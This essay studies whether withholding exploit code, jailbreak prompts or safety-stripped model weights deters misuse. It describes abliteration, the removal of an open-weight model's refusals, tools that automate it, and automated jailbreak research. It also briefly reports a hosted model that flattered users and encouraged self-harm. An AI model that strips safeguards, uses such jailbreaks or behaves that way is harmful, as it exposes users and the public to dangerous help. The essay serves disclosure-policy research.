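# Does withholding details deter misuse when replication is cheap?

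## What can be published and what can be held back

Researchers who look for weaknesses in a technology sometimes find a way to misuse it. They may find a flaw that lets strangers into a company's servers, a cheap way to strip the safety training from a chatbot, or the gene for a new toxin. They then have to decide how much to publish. A full account helps people defend against the attack, but it also helps others carry it out. Many researchers explain the method but withhold the working code, the modified model or the data.

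Disclosure by friction is a compromise in which researchers publish a method but hold back the ready-made result, called the artifact, so that a misuser must do some work. The artifact's rebuild cost is the money, time and skill needed to recreate it from the published account. A high rebuild cost prevents most people from recreating the artifact. If a hobbyist can recreate it in an afternoon for a few dollars, it is much less clear what withholding it achieves.

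### From a finding to a tool

Release is not a yes-or-no decision. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, drew up a menu for labs whose work could help people fake video, audio and text. It runs from bare ideas for harmful uses, through papers of varying detail, trained models, training data and source code, to a system that anyone can run. Labs can also vary the timing and the audience. Controlled access, for instance, means giving withheld details only to vetted people or organizations. Five steps are enough to follow a finding from discovery to misuse. (The "weights" in the table are the trained numbers that make up an AI model.)

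| Step | Software flaw | AI model with public weights | Work it saves a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that an attack exists | Notice of a serious flaw in a product | Report that a model's refusals come off | Looking for something worth trying |
| Method | Description of the flaw | Paper explaining the technique | Making the discovery |
| Code | Rough demonstration code | Script that alters the model | Most of the programming |
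| Finished artifact | Exploit that works on real systems | Altered weights, ready to download | Computing time, testing, failed attempts |
| Packaged tool or hosted service | Attack toolkit | One-command program, or an altered model behind a website | Nearly all the remaining skill |

Each level of disclosure helps different people. A bare claim that an attack is possible matters most to people who had not thought of it, such as a fraudster who learns that voice cloning exists. Models, data and code help adversaries who have some technical ability but lack good researchers. A finished program helps people with almost no skill. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that it also helps people with little motivation, who might try an attack for fun. Even a little extra effort could deter this last group.

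*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where people gain most from a publication because they can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a publication. Code does little for an expert who can rewrite the program from the paper, but it helps a weaker programmer a lot. Trained weights matter most to people who cannot pay for the training. Withholding code therefore mainly stops people who lack skill, while withholding weights mainly stops people who lack money. As rewriting code gets easier or training gets cheaper, withholding them stops fewer people.

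The last step, turning a technique into an easy-to-use product, can matter a great deal for misuse. According to Ovadya and Whittlestone, researchers could generate fairly convincing faces for well over a year before websites let anyone make one instantly. People setting up fake accounts then had portraits that a reverse image search could not trace to a real person. Researchers also built Face2Face, a system for changing someone's expressions in live video, but they withheld the code, and three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product. Withholding the code may not be the only reason, since AI engineers were scarce in 2019 and had other things to do.

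Software security has a formal scale for these steps. *Exploit Maturity*, from the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the scale's successive versions. In the older versions, an exploit starts out as unproven, then becomes a proof of concept that a skilled attacker may have to change substantially, then functional code that works in most situations, and finally a reliable automated tool. The current version has fewer levels. Its top value, "Attacked", applies if anyone has reported an attack or if a toolkit that simplifies the attack exists, in public or in private.

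A finding seldom stays as hard to use as its discoverer left it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that even a paper without code will often prompt further work that makes the attack easier. Some of that work comes from republishers, who rebuild a withheld artifact and make it public so that others need not rebuild it. Once one republisher has done this, everyone else can download the artifact, and it is very hard to make access difficult again. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this one-way movement an "access ratchet".

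### Open-weight models and their refusals

A model's weights determine how it turns an input into an output. Some companies keep them private and let customers reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek and Alibaba do this, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 with its gpt-oss models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors. Open weights let a university or a small firm start from a trained model without paying for that training.

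A misuser starts from the same public artifact as a cautious researcher. That artifact was the expensive part to produce, and whatever the researcher withholds afterwards is a comparatively small change to it.

The most important alteration here is to a model's refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with explosives. One way around this training is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests of well-guarded systems in which sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a jailbreak doesn't change the model itself, and a company that hosts its own model can watch for jailbreaks and train the model to resist them.

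Someone with a model's weights can edit them to remove its refusals without retraining it, a technique called abliteration. The idea is that refusing corresponds, in many models, to a particular direction in the model's internal activity, and the edit deletes that direction. The result is a safety-stripped model, an open-weight model that no longer refuses harmful requests. People online usually call these models "uncensored".

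Abliteration has more side effects than its reputation suggests. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with their abliterated versions on a decision task that gave them nothing to refuse. The originals made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, yet the abliterated versions behaved measurably differently, with one becoming less confident in its decisions and the other more confident. Someone who wants harmful answers may not care about these side effects, but they matter more to anyone planning to use an abliterated model as an autonomous agent.

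Removing a model's refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, said Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company Alice, in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026). He said it can now be done on a laptop costing about $400. A free program called Heretic automates the process and can finish in a few minutes. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models at the time, meaning models with their refusals removed. At least one company sells hosted access to such models, so customers don't have to download them.

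In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) made 46 models stripped of their refusals to compare removal methods. Young released 36 of them openly because other people had already published comparable versions of the same base models, though Young did not argue that those versions worked equally well. Young found no public stripped version of one base model, OLMo-2-32B, and put all five of its variants behind a gate. The gate requires an account and records who asks, but it approves everyone automatically, and Young says it does not limit who can obtain the weights. Young kept the five models built on Google's Gemma 2 private because the license may forbid sharing them. Young also withheld the models' answers to harmful prompts.

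### Software flaws and the patch gap

People in software security have argued about disclosure for much longer. They usually have to decide whether to publish a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that an attacker can use a flaw. The code may only crash a program, or it may be a finished attack. The prevailing norm is coordinated disclosure. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* explains that the discoverer usually tells the company or community that makes the software before telling the public. The two sides then agree on a date and publish together.

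Published vulnerability reports typically leave out critical details such as the proof of concept, according to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*. The same guide lists "limited disclosure", the field's closest term for disclosure by friction. The finder releases only some of the information to slow exploit development until the vendor has produced a fix and users have it, at which point the reason for withholding ends.

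Users remain exposed after a fix is published until they install it, a period called the patch gap. Issuing a warning without a fix can also do harm. CERT/CC notes that if users have no specific action to take, publicity can give attackers an advantage for as long as the problem lasts.

Software is still a favorable case for publication. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and that the patch removes the flaw completely. Automatic updates then carry it to users, and on a website it takes effect at once. They contrast this with master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary one. There was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up the master key, and that change would have had to be made building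 by building. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility, but he had followed the habits of computer security, where publication leads to a fix.

### Released weights stay released

Open-weight models are more like the locks than the software. A vendor can patch a software flaw and a company can update a model it hosts, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

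Open-weight models also differ from ordinary software in who has to install a fix. The person who installs a software patch is the potential victim, who has every reason to want it. With an open-weight model, the misuser holds the copy and can keep using it even after the developer publishes a version that refuses harmful requests more reliably.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the risks as spreading irreversibly once weights are out. Taking a model down leaves existing copies in circulation, but it can affect how many more people get one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from a hosting site as a significant barrier for many casual misusers, even if determined ones find a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* makes a similar case for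 halting downloads, and adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. The effect of takedowns may not last, though. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR about work to keep the tool available if platforms start removing abliterated models.

If holding back an exploit delays attackers by a month, the patch may be in place before they finish. A stripped model can't be patched, so the same delay helps only if somebody uses the time to protect the things the model could help attack, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

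### What withholding could achieve

Withholding details could have at least three effects, which people often conflate. It could delay misuse, so that the same people do the same harm later. It could reduce the number of people who misuse the work, because some lack the skill, money or patience to rebuild what was withheld. It could also slow defenders, who may need the withheld material to test their protections.

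Suppose rebuilding a withheld artifact costs $50 and takes an evening. That would barely delay a determined attacker, but it may deter a large share of the people who would have clicked on a link out of curiosity, and so reduce the number of misusers. If someone republishes the artifact two weeks later, those people can get it too, and withholding it will have achieved little more than a two-week delay.

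People can easily underestimate how much withholding models hinders defenders. Young released stripped models along with the settings that produced them so that other researchers could rerun the audit on the same weights and test defenses and detectors against fixed targets. The settings alone would not have been enough, because some models came out slightly different when Young rebuilt them on other hardware. Someone planning misuse can use any version that works, but an auditor needs the exact model, so withholding it in a case like this could hinder the auditor more.

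Ovadya and Whittlestone report that some people consider restriction futile in the long run wherever incentives are strong or barriers are low. Others think that slowing a technology down still makes a real difference, especially if it leaves time to build defenses. Much of this disagreement is factual and concerns how far withholding an artifact delays or prevents misuse when other people can rebuild it cheaply.

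Misuse that never happened is hard to count. CERT/CC points out that attackers can find a flaw however carefully its discoverer handles the disclosure, and that many flaws might never be attacked. So we can't conclude much about whether withholding an exploit worked from a year without attacks or from a single attack. Comparisons can provide better evidence. Case histories show how long it took for an equivalent to appear after a lab decided to withhold a model. Experiments can measure how hard it is to rebuild a jailbreak from a paper, or an exploit from a patch. Large-scale records can show how many attacks occurred before and after exploit code came out, and how many models had their safeguards removed before and after a tool made this easy. In some biology cases, a misuser needs more than written instructions. Interviews with people who publish attacks can reveal what they hoped to prevent,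 but other evidence is needed to show whether they prevented it.

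## What people who publish attacks hold back, and why

Exploit writers regularly have to decide how much of their work to release. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026) asked 16 of them how they decide. One participant compared an exploit to a knife, whose maker can't control whether the next owner uses it to feed a family or to kill someone.

The researchers recruited people through a sign-up form shared on social media and mailing lists, at conferences and through recommendations. The form drew 33 replies, and they picked 16 people from these and their other contacts. All 16 were men who had written at least one exploit from start to finish, and they came from five continents. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two researchers independently labeled the themes in every transcript and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.857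 (1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance).

### What the exploit writers withhold

Much of what these people write never becomes public. Six of the 16 had published none of their exploits, including one who put his total at 2,000 and another who put his at 300. The totals aren't comparable, since each man used his own definition of an exploit.

Some people who publish attacks withhold an exploit only for a time. P8 (the paper identifies participants by number) breaks into companies' systems to test their security. He writes weaponized exploits, meaning ones ready for a real attack, and often puts them on his website "maybe after a year or two, when everything is fixed". P10 also waits for a patch, then gives users a few months to install it. P1 was less confident about waiting for a patch because of the patch gap, the delay before a fix reaches users' systems.

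P4 rarely shares his real code, even with the companies whose products he tests. He tells them about the flaw but doesn't trust all of their security teams. He had heard of people who sent a company their code and found it online a few days later. His caution may make flaws harder to fix, since another participant pointed out that an exploit helps the people fixing a flaw to reproduce it. P13 sends his complete exploits to his country's disclosure body, which he trusts, but keeps them from the public.

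Attackers obtained a full exploit that P1 had worked on, and it affected several organizations. He distanced himself afterwards. Al Alsadi and colleagues don't report how the exploit got out. If someone stole or leaked it, not publishing it would have made no difference.

P12, by contrast, published an exploit because he felt ignored. He had reported a flaw to Microsoft and, by his account, nothing happened, so he put his script on the web. Three days later, a patch arrived through Windows Update. Publication may have sped up the patch, but three days is short enough that Microsoft could already have been preparing it.

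Another of P12's stories shows that a short description can be enough for an attacker with the right skills. He told an anonymous online group that he could run certain commands on a Microsoft website but did not have full remote code execution, which would have let him run his own programs there. He had no finished exploit to share, but another member worked out the rest and knocked the servers offline for two or three minutes. That member then refused to share the code and logged out.

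People also keep exploits to themselves for reasons unrelated to protecting anyone. P12 kept quiet about a flaw in Facebook's chat feature so that he could continue using it, and he did so for about two months until Facebook fixed it. Other participants mentioned legal risk, reputation, burnout and flaws too trivial to report. The number of unpublished exploits is therefore a poor measure of how much their writers worry about misuse.

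Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these practices exist and how people justify them. The researchers had found 95% of their detailed themes by the twelfth interview, so a few more interviews with similar people would probably have added little. But the interviews can't show how common the practices are. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and someone who currently sells exploits to criminals has little reason to volunteer. Al Alsadi and colleagues call a vendor's responsiveness the main factor in disclosure decisions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this sample, and the cases of unresponsive vendors they describe come from just two participants.

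The researchers checked many participants' skills by looking up flaws credited to them or watching them run an exploit, but they had no comparable way to check the effects of withholding. P8 can't know whether anyone would have used his exploits during the year or two he withheld them, or whether somebody else built an equivalent in that time. Rebuilding a withheld exploit may also be getting easier. P1 recommended using AI for a first draft of an exploit, and people trying to rebuild one can use the same help.

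### What AI researchers withhold

Explicit withholding is fairly rare in at least one part of AI research. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, later extended to papers from 2026) examined 54 papers that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Such an agent is close to a finished artifact because anyone who obtains it can point it at a new target.

Code is public for 21 papers, and another six print offensive prompts without the full code. Only four papers mention withholding code or restricting access for security reasons. The other 23 don't mention availability. Many of those 23 teams may have kept their code private, but security may not have been the reason, since researchers also withhold code because it is messy or because they hope to sell it.

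In the same sample, 57% of papers acknowledge that others could misuse the work, but only 15% report a concrete step to reduce the risk for the public. In nine papers the researchers deliberately got around a model's safeguards, and none mentions telling the company that made the model. Most of the papers predate the rules that security conferences set for 2026. USENIX Security, for instance, now requires authors to list their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated. All six conferences that Happe and Cito reviewed reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply.

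Some recent papers explain in detail what they leave out. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated jailbreak that got past filters protecting Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, told both companies about it at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced the attack and began working on defenses. The paper explains the core algorithm but omits the code, the attack strings and many details that made the method faster and more stable.

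The team published because they thought defenders needed to know about a weakness that no single patch can remove. They also argued that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar ideas already. If so, withholding the details mainly hinders less skilled people, who might manage to run the attack but would struggle to develop it.

Davies and colleagues also tested whether withholding the details made the attack harder to rebuild, which none of the other AI papers discussed here did. They watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that doing so still takes substantial research and development. They don't report how many engineers took part, how long they worked or whether any succeeded. The attack originally took months to develop. Rebuilding it from a description should take less time, but it's unclear how much less. Systems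 such as *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which uses AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code, may reduce that time further.

In *ADVERSA*, independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley (2026) assumed that withholding details helps prevent misuse. Owiredu-Ashley had one AI model try to jailbreak three leading chatbots in 15 conversations, and it succeeded in four. The researcher withheld the exact prompts, reasoning that their wording could help attackers more than it would help research, but offered them to other researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any company in advance because the general tricks were already well known.

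However, the paper also announces the release of the attacking model. Anyone able to run it could generate new prompts, so withholding the old ones may not slow misuse much. *REPRO* (2026), on an automated system for finding jailbreaks, similarly releases the system's code, a library of attack strategies and starting prompts, but not the full collection of attacks. It describes this as "an ongoing judgment rather than a settled one". In both cases, the difficulty of rebuilding the withheld attacks depends largely on how hard the released tool is to run, which neither paper measures.

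Researchers who think their attacks are easy to replicate can still differ on how much to publish. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that anyone who can write a prompt can carry out. Its authors therefore thought that hiding the method would provide little security. They sent OpenAI the full details first, then published the prompt templates with the harmful content removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes using AI agents to identify people in an Anthropic interview dataset. Its author also thought that motivated attackers could plausibly find the method themselves, but withheld the detailed prompts, partly because the attack was so easy to carry out.

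An attack that is easy to run may still be hard to rebuild. If the hard part is finding a prompt that works, withholding the prompt could stop many people who could easily have pasted it into a chat window. But if they can write their own from a description of the trick, withholding the prompt will stop hardly anyone. Neither paper reports a test of which situation applied.

Some authors expect more good from openness. *Moral Combat* (2026) describes the mechanics of a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as moral ones. It acknowledges that others could misuse them, but argues that transparency will push developers to build stronger safeguards, much as P12 believed that publishing his script would push Microsoft. It too argues for this effect without measuring it.

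According to *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026), hobbyists are among the top producers of jailbreak prompts and usually share them in online forums, often describing this as freeing the model. A researcher who withholds a prompt protects very little if an equally good one is already circulating.

### Controlled access at MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a more formal arrangement than sharing prompts on request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with known jailbreaks and found that unsafe answers rose from about 11% to about 19%. They published overall grades for each model, results for broad types of attack and the rules for scoring answers. They withheld the prompts, templates and code, and didn't reveal which attacks they had used. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers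 can examine the withheld material under controlled conditions. So far, one member organization has reviewed the attack implementations.

The team treated every release as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm. Among other things, they considered whether attackers lack information or physical materials, since withholding information does less good if materials are the real obstacle. They held back each model's results on child sexual exploitation because they couldn't yet attach reliable margins of error, not because they feared misuse. Child-safety experts told them these results would be useful to organizations that respond to such exploitation, and the team expects to publish them later.

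It is uncertain how much withholding details hinders attackers. Maple and colleagues took all their jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so an attacker could look in many of the same places. The attacker would still have to choose among the jailbreaks and get them working. The team cite other people's work for the claim that publishing prompts makes misuse easier, and report no test of their own.

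MLCommons has another reason to keep its test prompts secret. If they were public, developers could train their models on them and score well without making the models safer in general. MLCommons would still need to keep its prompts out of the training data even if every attacker could write equivalent ones in an afternoon.

### What AI companies' policies cover

Coordinated disclosure requires a company that will accept the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, covering changes up to August 2025. They found no public channel for reporting flaws at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% offered rewards for valid reports, but only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-specific problems.

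Those that did treated different types of problem very differently. The counts below show how often policies explicitly included or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying or stealing a model | 9 | 1 |
| Planted instructions that hijack a model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
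| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Companies' reward programs mostly accept reports of AI problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behavior are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. OpenAI and seven other companies directed reports of such problems to another channel, without a reward. Anthropic instead expanded its reward program to cover ways around its safeguards.

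A company whose policy excludes jailbreaks may still act on a report of one. OpenAI worked on defenses after the UK team's report, and Piao and colleagues found that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed AI flaws that its policy didn't mention. The jailbreak figures come from only 11 policies, and companies were revising their policies quickly at the time.

Still, these exclusions make it harder to wait for a fix and then publish, as P8 and P10 do. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may get no promise of a fix, and so no natural date for releasing the details. Publishing to pressure the company into a fix, as P12 did, works only if the company can still fix the problem, and it can't fix open weights that people have already downloaded.

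## When holding details back should work in theory

Whether withholding details protects anyone depends on whether attackers rebuild the missing part or give up, and on whether defenders use the extra time. Researchers have argued for three approaches: publishing everything, publishing only the method, and giving the details to vetted people.

### Publish everything

In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that software companies fix flaws only under public pressure. A flaw mostly harms a company's customers, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Companies used to ignore private reports, he wrote, and when researchers announced a flaw without the details, companies called it "theoretical" and still ignored it. They started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details. Schneier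 approved of giving companies advance notice, but thought it worked only because they knew full publication could follow.

If Schneier is right, a method without a working demonstration may not persuade the people who need to act on it. But his argument assumes that a company can fix the problem, and he supports it with a historical account that doesn't count cases.

Defenders may also need the exploit code itself. *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a blog post from Johannes Kepler University in Austria by someone who builds security protections, argues that researchers should release complete exploits once users have had time to patch. Developers can run a complete exploit to check whether a flaw is still open, which is much harder with code that only crashes the program. Studying several exploits can also suggest protections against whole families of attacks.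 The author admits to being unable to write such exploits even from a detailed description, so withholding the code would stop this defender as well as unskilled attackers.

Publication also reaches defenders whom nobody could have contacted privately. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argued that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many users, when there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and when no authority can make them all adopt a defense. Free software with millions of anonymous users fits this description. An army, by contrast, can show its troops a map of its minefields without showing the enemy.

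### Publish the method only

Publishing only the method keeps some of the benefits of full publication. Defenders learn about the danger and other researchers can build on the idea, but people who can't or won't rebuild the missing part can't use the method.

*Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of abliterated coding models, is a typical example. It released its scoring tools and overall results but withheld the altered models, the scripts for making them and the insecure code the models wrote. It also states that anyone able to abliterate such a model does not need the paper. If so, withholding these things can only hinder people who lack that skill.

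Withholding details is also easy, and many researchers take no other precaution against misuse. Happe and Cito found no other concrete countermeasure in the papers on AI hacking agents that released neither code nor prompts.

Shevlane (2022) objected in *Structured Access* that there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to use a technology well but not enough to misuse it. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that its developers at Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it, because they worried that the text would be offensive. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. Shevlane accepted that people determined enough to find the code might be more responsible on average, but thought this was a very imprecise way to control use.

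The objection is strongest if the aim is to block bad uses and allow good ones. Withholding details can still achieve the more modest aim of reducing the number of misusers without burdening everyone else too much. This works if misusers are mostly less skilled or less patient than legitimate users, but it backfires if they are more determined than the students and small firms who also need the artifact.

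### Give vetted people access

Shevlane's alternative was to let people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, block individual users and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. The developer can't do any of this once people have their own copy, which they can also share with others.

Many arrangements that researchers call controlled access lack these advantages. *Willing but Unable* plans to offer its altered models to academics who state a research purpose. *DACE* (2026), a paper on training models to resist attacks, offers its full archive of attacks to people who agree not to misuse it. If recipients get their own copies, these arrangements depend on every recipient keeping the material private.

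Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposed four risk levels for AI tools used in biology. They would fully release a tool only at the lowest level. At higher levels, they would check users less strictly if the tool stayed on a server than if users could download it. They also noted that publishing a model's code and training data but withholding its weights restricts access only if the people the developer is worried about can't afford to retrain the model.

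The data can be the part worth guarding. Developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, and the model did poorly on them. Other researchers then trained it further on such viruses, and its predictions improved. Some of those researchers also co-wrote *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which therefore proposes controlling a narrow set of newly created data before anyone publishes it. The proposal has five levels, with no restrictions on the lowest, which covers the vast majority of biological data. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would run their programs on a secure computer and take away only checked results.

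Controlled access has greater drawbacks than the other two options. Somebody has to run the servers and decide who qualifies, and a capable researcher without a university post may not get in. Controlled access also has to start before release.

### What tips the balance

The three positions rest on different assumptions about attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework lists those assumptions so that people can check them one at a time. It compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

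| Factor | For attackers | For defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the knowledge anyway | Could they discover it themselves, or get it from each other or another publication? | Would they have found the insight, or known about the danger, without the publication? |
| Ability to use it | Would they read and understand it? Does it contain enough to act on? Can they turn defensive knowledge into an attack? | Can they understand it and turn knowledge of an attack into a defense? |
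| People working on a solution | – | How many more would join in? |
| Existence of a solution | – | Is the weakness superficial or fundamental? Can anyone detect the attack, and would that be enough? |
| Cost of spreading the solution | – | Can one organization impose it, or must many people change what they do? |

The more harm an attack could do, the more each of these answers matters. Some knowledge helps attackers but not defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, which doesn't help someone build a bomb shelter.

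Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true.

Most of these factors favor disclosing software flaws, largely because patches work so well. Attackers may also find a flaw without help, since flaws are plentiful and usually easier to find than scientific discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had adopted computer security's conclusions without checking that the same conditions held in AI.

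They gave three reasons to doubt it. First, AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are hard to patch. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting the habit of recognizing people by voice, which nobody wants to give up. Second, software that detects AI output is an unreliable defense. Attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on phone calls could mean listening to all of them and raising false alarms. Third, the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, so they are the most likely to have had the idea already.

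Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples rather than measurements, and they left out the general benefits of open science. Their second and third reasons fit some kinds of AI research better than others. For example, a jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to a software flaw, because the company can change the model or add a filter.

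AI has since made independent discovery in software much faster. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), the programmer Jeff Kaufman describes a Linux flaw that two people reported nine hours apart. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a Linux kernel developer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

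These reports come from people trying to help, but attackers can use the same AI tools, so keeping a vulnerability secret for 90 days is less useful than it was. Kaufman favors very short periods of secrecy instead, since AI also helps defenders work faster. Bagnall adds that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit. That makes it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, at least when the concern is opportunistic attackers with little skill.

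### A few experts or many amateurs

Whether easy rediscovery makes secrecy pointless depends on who might misuse the information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) says researchers can share easily discovered facts widely if the likely misusers are a few highly skilled groups, because those groups probably know them or soon will. It says publishing such facts can be risky when the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have worked the facts out themselves.

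People who say that "anyone could figure this out" are often thinking of the first group. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that some governments that run disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who could do the work themselves, but that most potential wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power.

Lewis and colleagues also considered projects that require several pieces of information. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to publish, because it saves a misuser the most work. That piece may be hands-on skill or a widely useful technique rather than an experimental result. A single piece is less hazardous if many others are still missing, and more hazardous if it can replace something the misuser lacks, such as money or equipment.

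These two principles lead to different conclusions about safety-stripped models. The trained model, which is the hardest part to produce, is already public, so withholding a stripped version does little to stop a skilled group. But if thousands of unskilled people would use a stripped model and few of them would make one themselves, even this small obstacle could matter.

Lewis and colleagues also warn that a fact can become more dangerous as the techniques needed to use it get cheaper, so researchers should consider the coming years as well as the present. They add that secrecy can backfire if it starts late, because a public argument about whether to suppress a finding draws attention to it and reveals to attackers which approach the experts fear.

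### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how these effects combine. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose a finished artifact takes one hour to use, and rebuilding it first brings the total to 20 hours. Of 1,000 people tempted to misuse it, 600 would not spend an hour on it, 380 would spend more than one hour but less than 20, and the remaining 20 would spend longer. If the researcher publishes the artifact, 400 people misuse it, compared with 20 if the researcher withholds it. Withholding stops exactly the people who would spend enough time to use the finished artifact but not enough to rebuild it and then use it.

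Now suppose that an AI assistant cuts the total time from 20 hours to two, and that 150 of the 380 people would spend at least two hours. Withholding would then stop 230 people instead of 380. It would still prevent more than half of the misuse, even though rebuilding has become much quicker. How much misuse this friction prevents depends on how many people are only slightly motivated, which can't be determined from a short rebuild time alone.

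This assumes that everyone works alone. But the 230 people who wouldn't rebuild the artifact themselves would download it if someone else rebuilt and published it, so withholding stops them only until someone does.

Suppose *m* people can rebuild the artifact, and each independently republishes it at a rate of *r* per month. Their rates add to *m* × *r*, so the expected wait for the first republication is 1/(*m* × *r*) months. With 50 capable people and a rate of 2% a month, that is 1/(50 × 0.02), or one month.

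| Capable people | Monthly rate for each | Expected wait |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2% | 10 months |
| 50 | 2% | 1 month |
| 500 | 2% | 3 days |
| 50 | 0.2% | 10 months |

In the one-month example, 49 of the 50 do nothing in a typical month, yet the chance that the artifact is still unavailable after three months is only about 5%.

Withholding details therefore becomes less effective in two ways as rebuilding gets easier. The work puts off fewer people, and more people are able to republish. The second effect could easily matter more. If the AI assistant raises the number of capable people from 50 to 500, the expected wait before someone republishes falls from a month to three days.

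*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes a closely related problem. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The paper shows that this can cause harm even when everyone means well. If each of four people has a 16% chance of wrongly judging a harmful action beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Republishers who want attention or money would raise it further.

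Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should talk to each other first, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In the model, that lowers *r*. But the expected wait depends on the total rate, and one person can supply all of it. If 49 people promise never to republish and the fiftieth does so at a rate of 100% a month, the expected wait is still one month.

AI research makes such restraint hard to organize. Shevlane notes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that the more than 1,000 papers accepted in 2020 by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, came from nearly 500 organizations. Universities can do little to stop their staff from publishing, and researchers' careers depend on publication. When a lab announces that a model is too risky to release, other researchers may think rebuilding it would make a good paper. Fewer people can rebuild a model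 that needs scarce data or expensive computing, so withholding a huge model may work better than withholding a short script.

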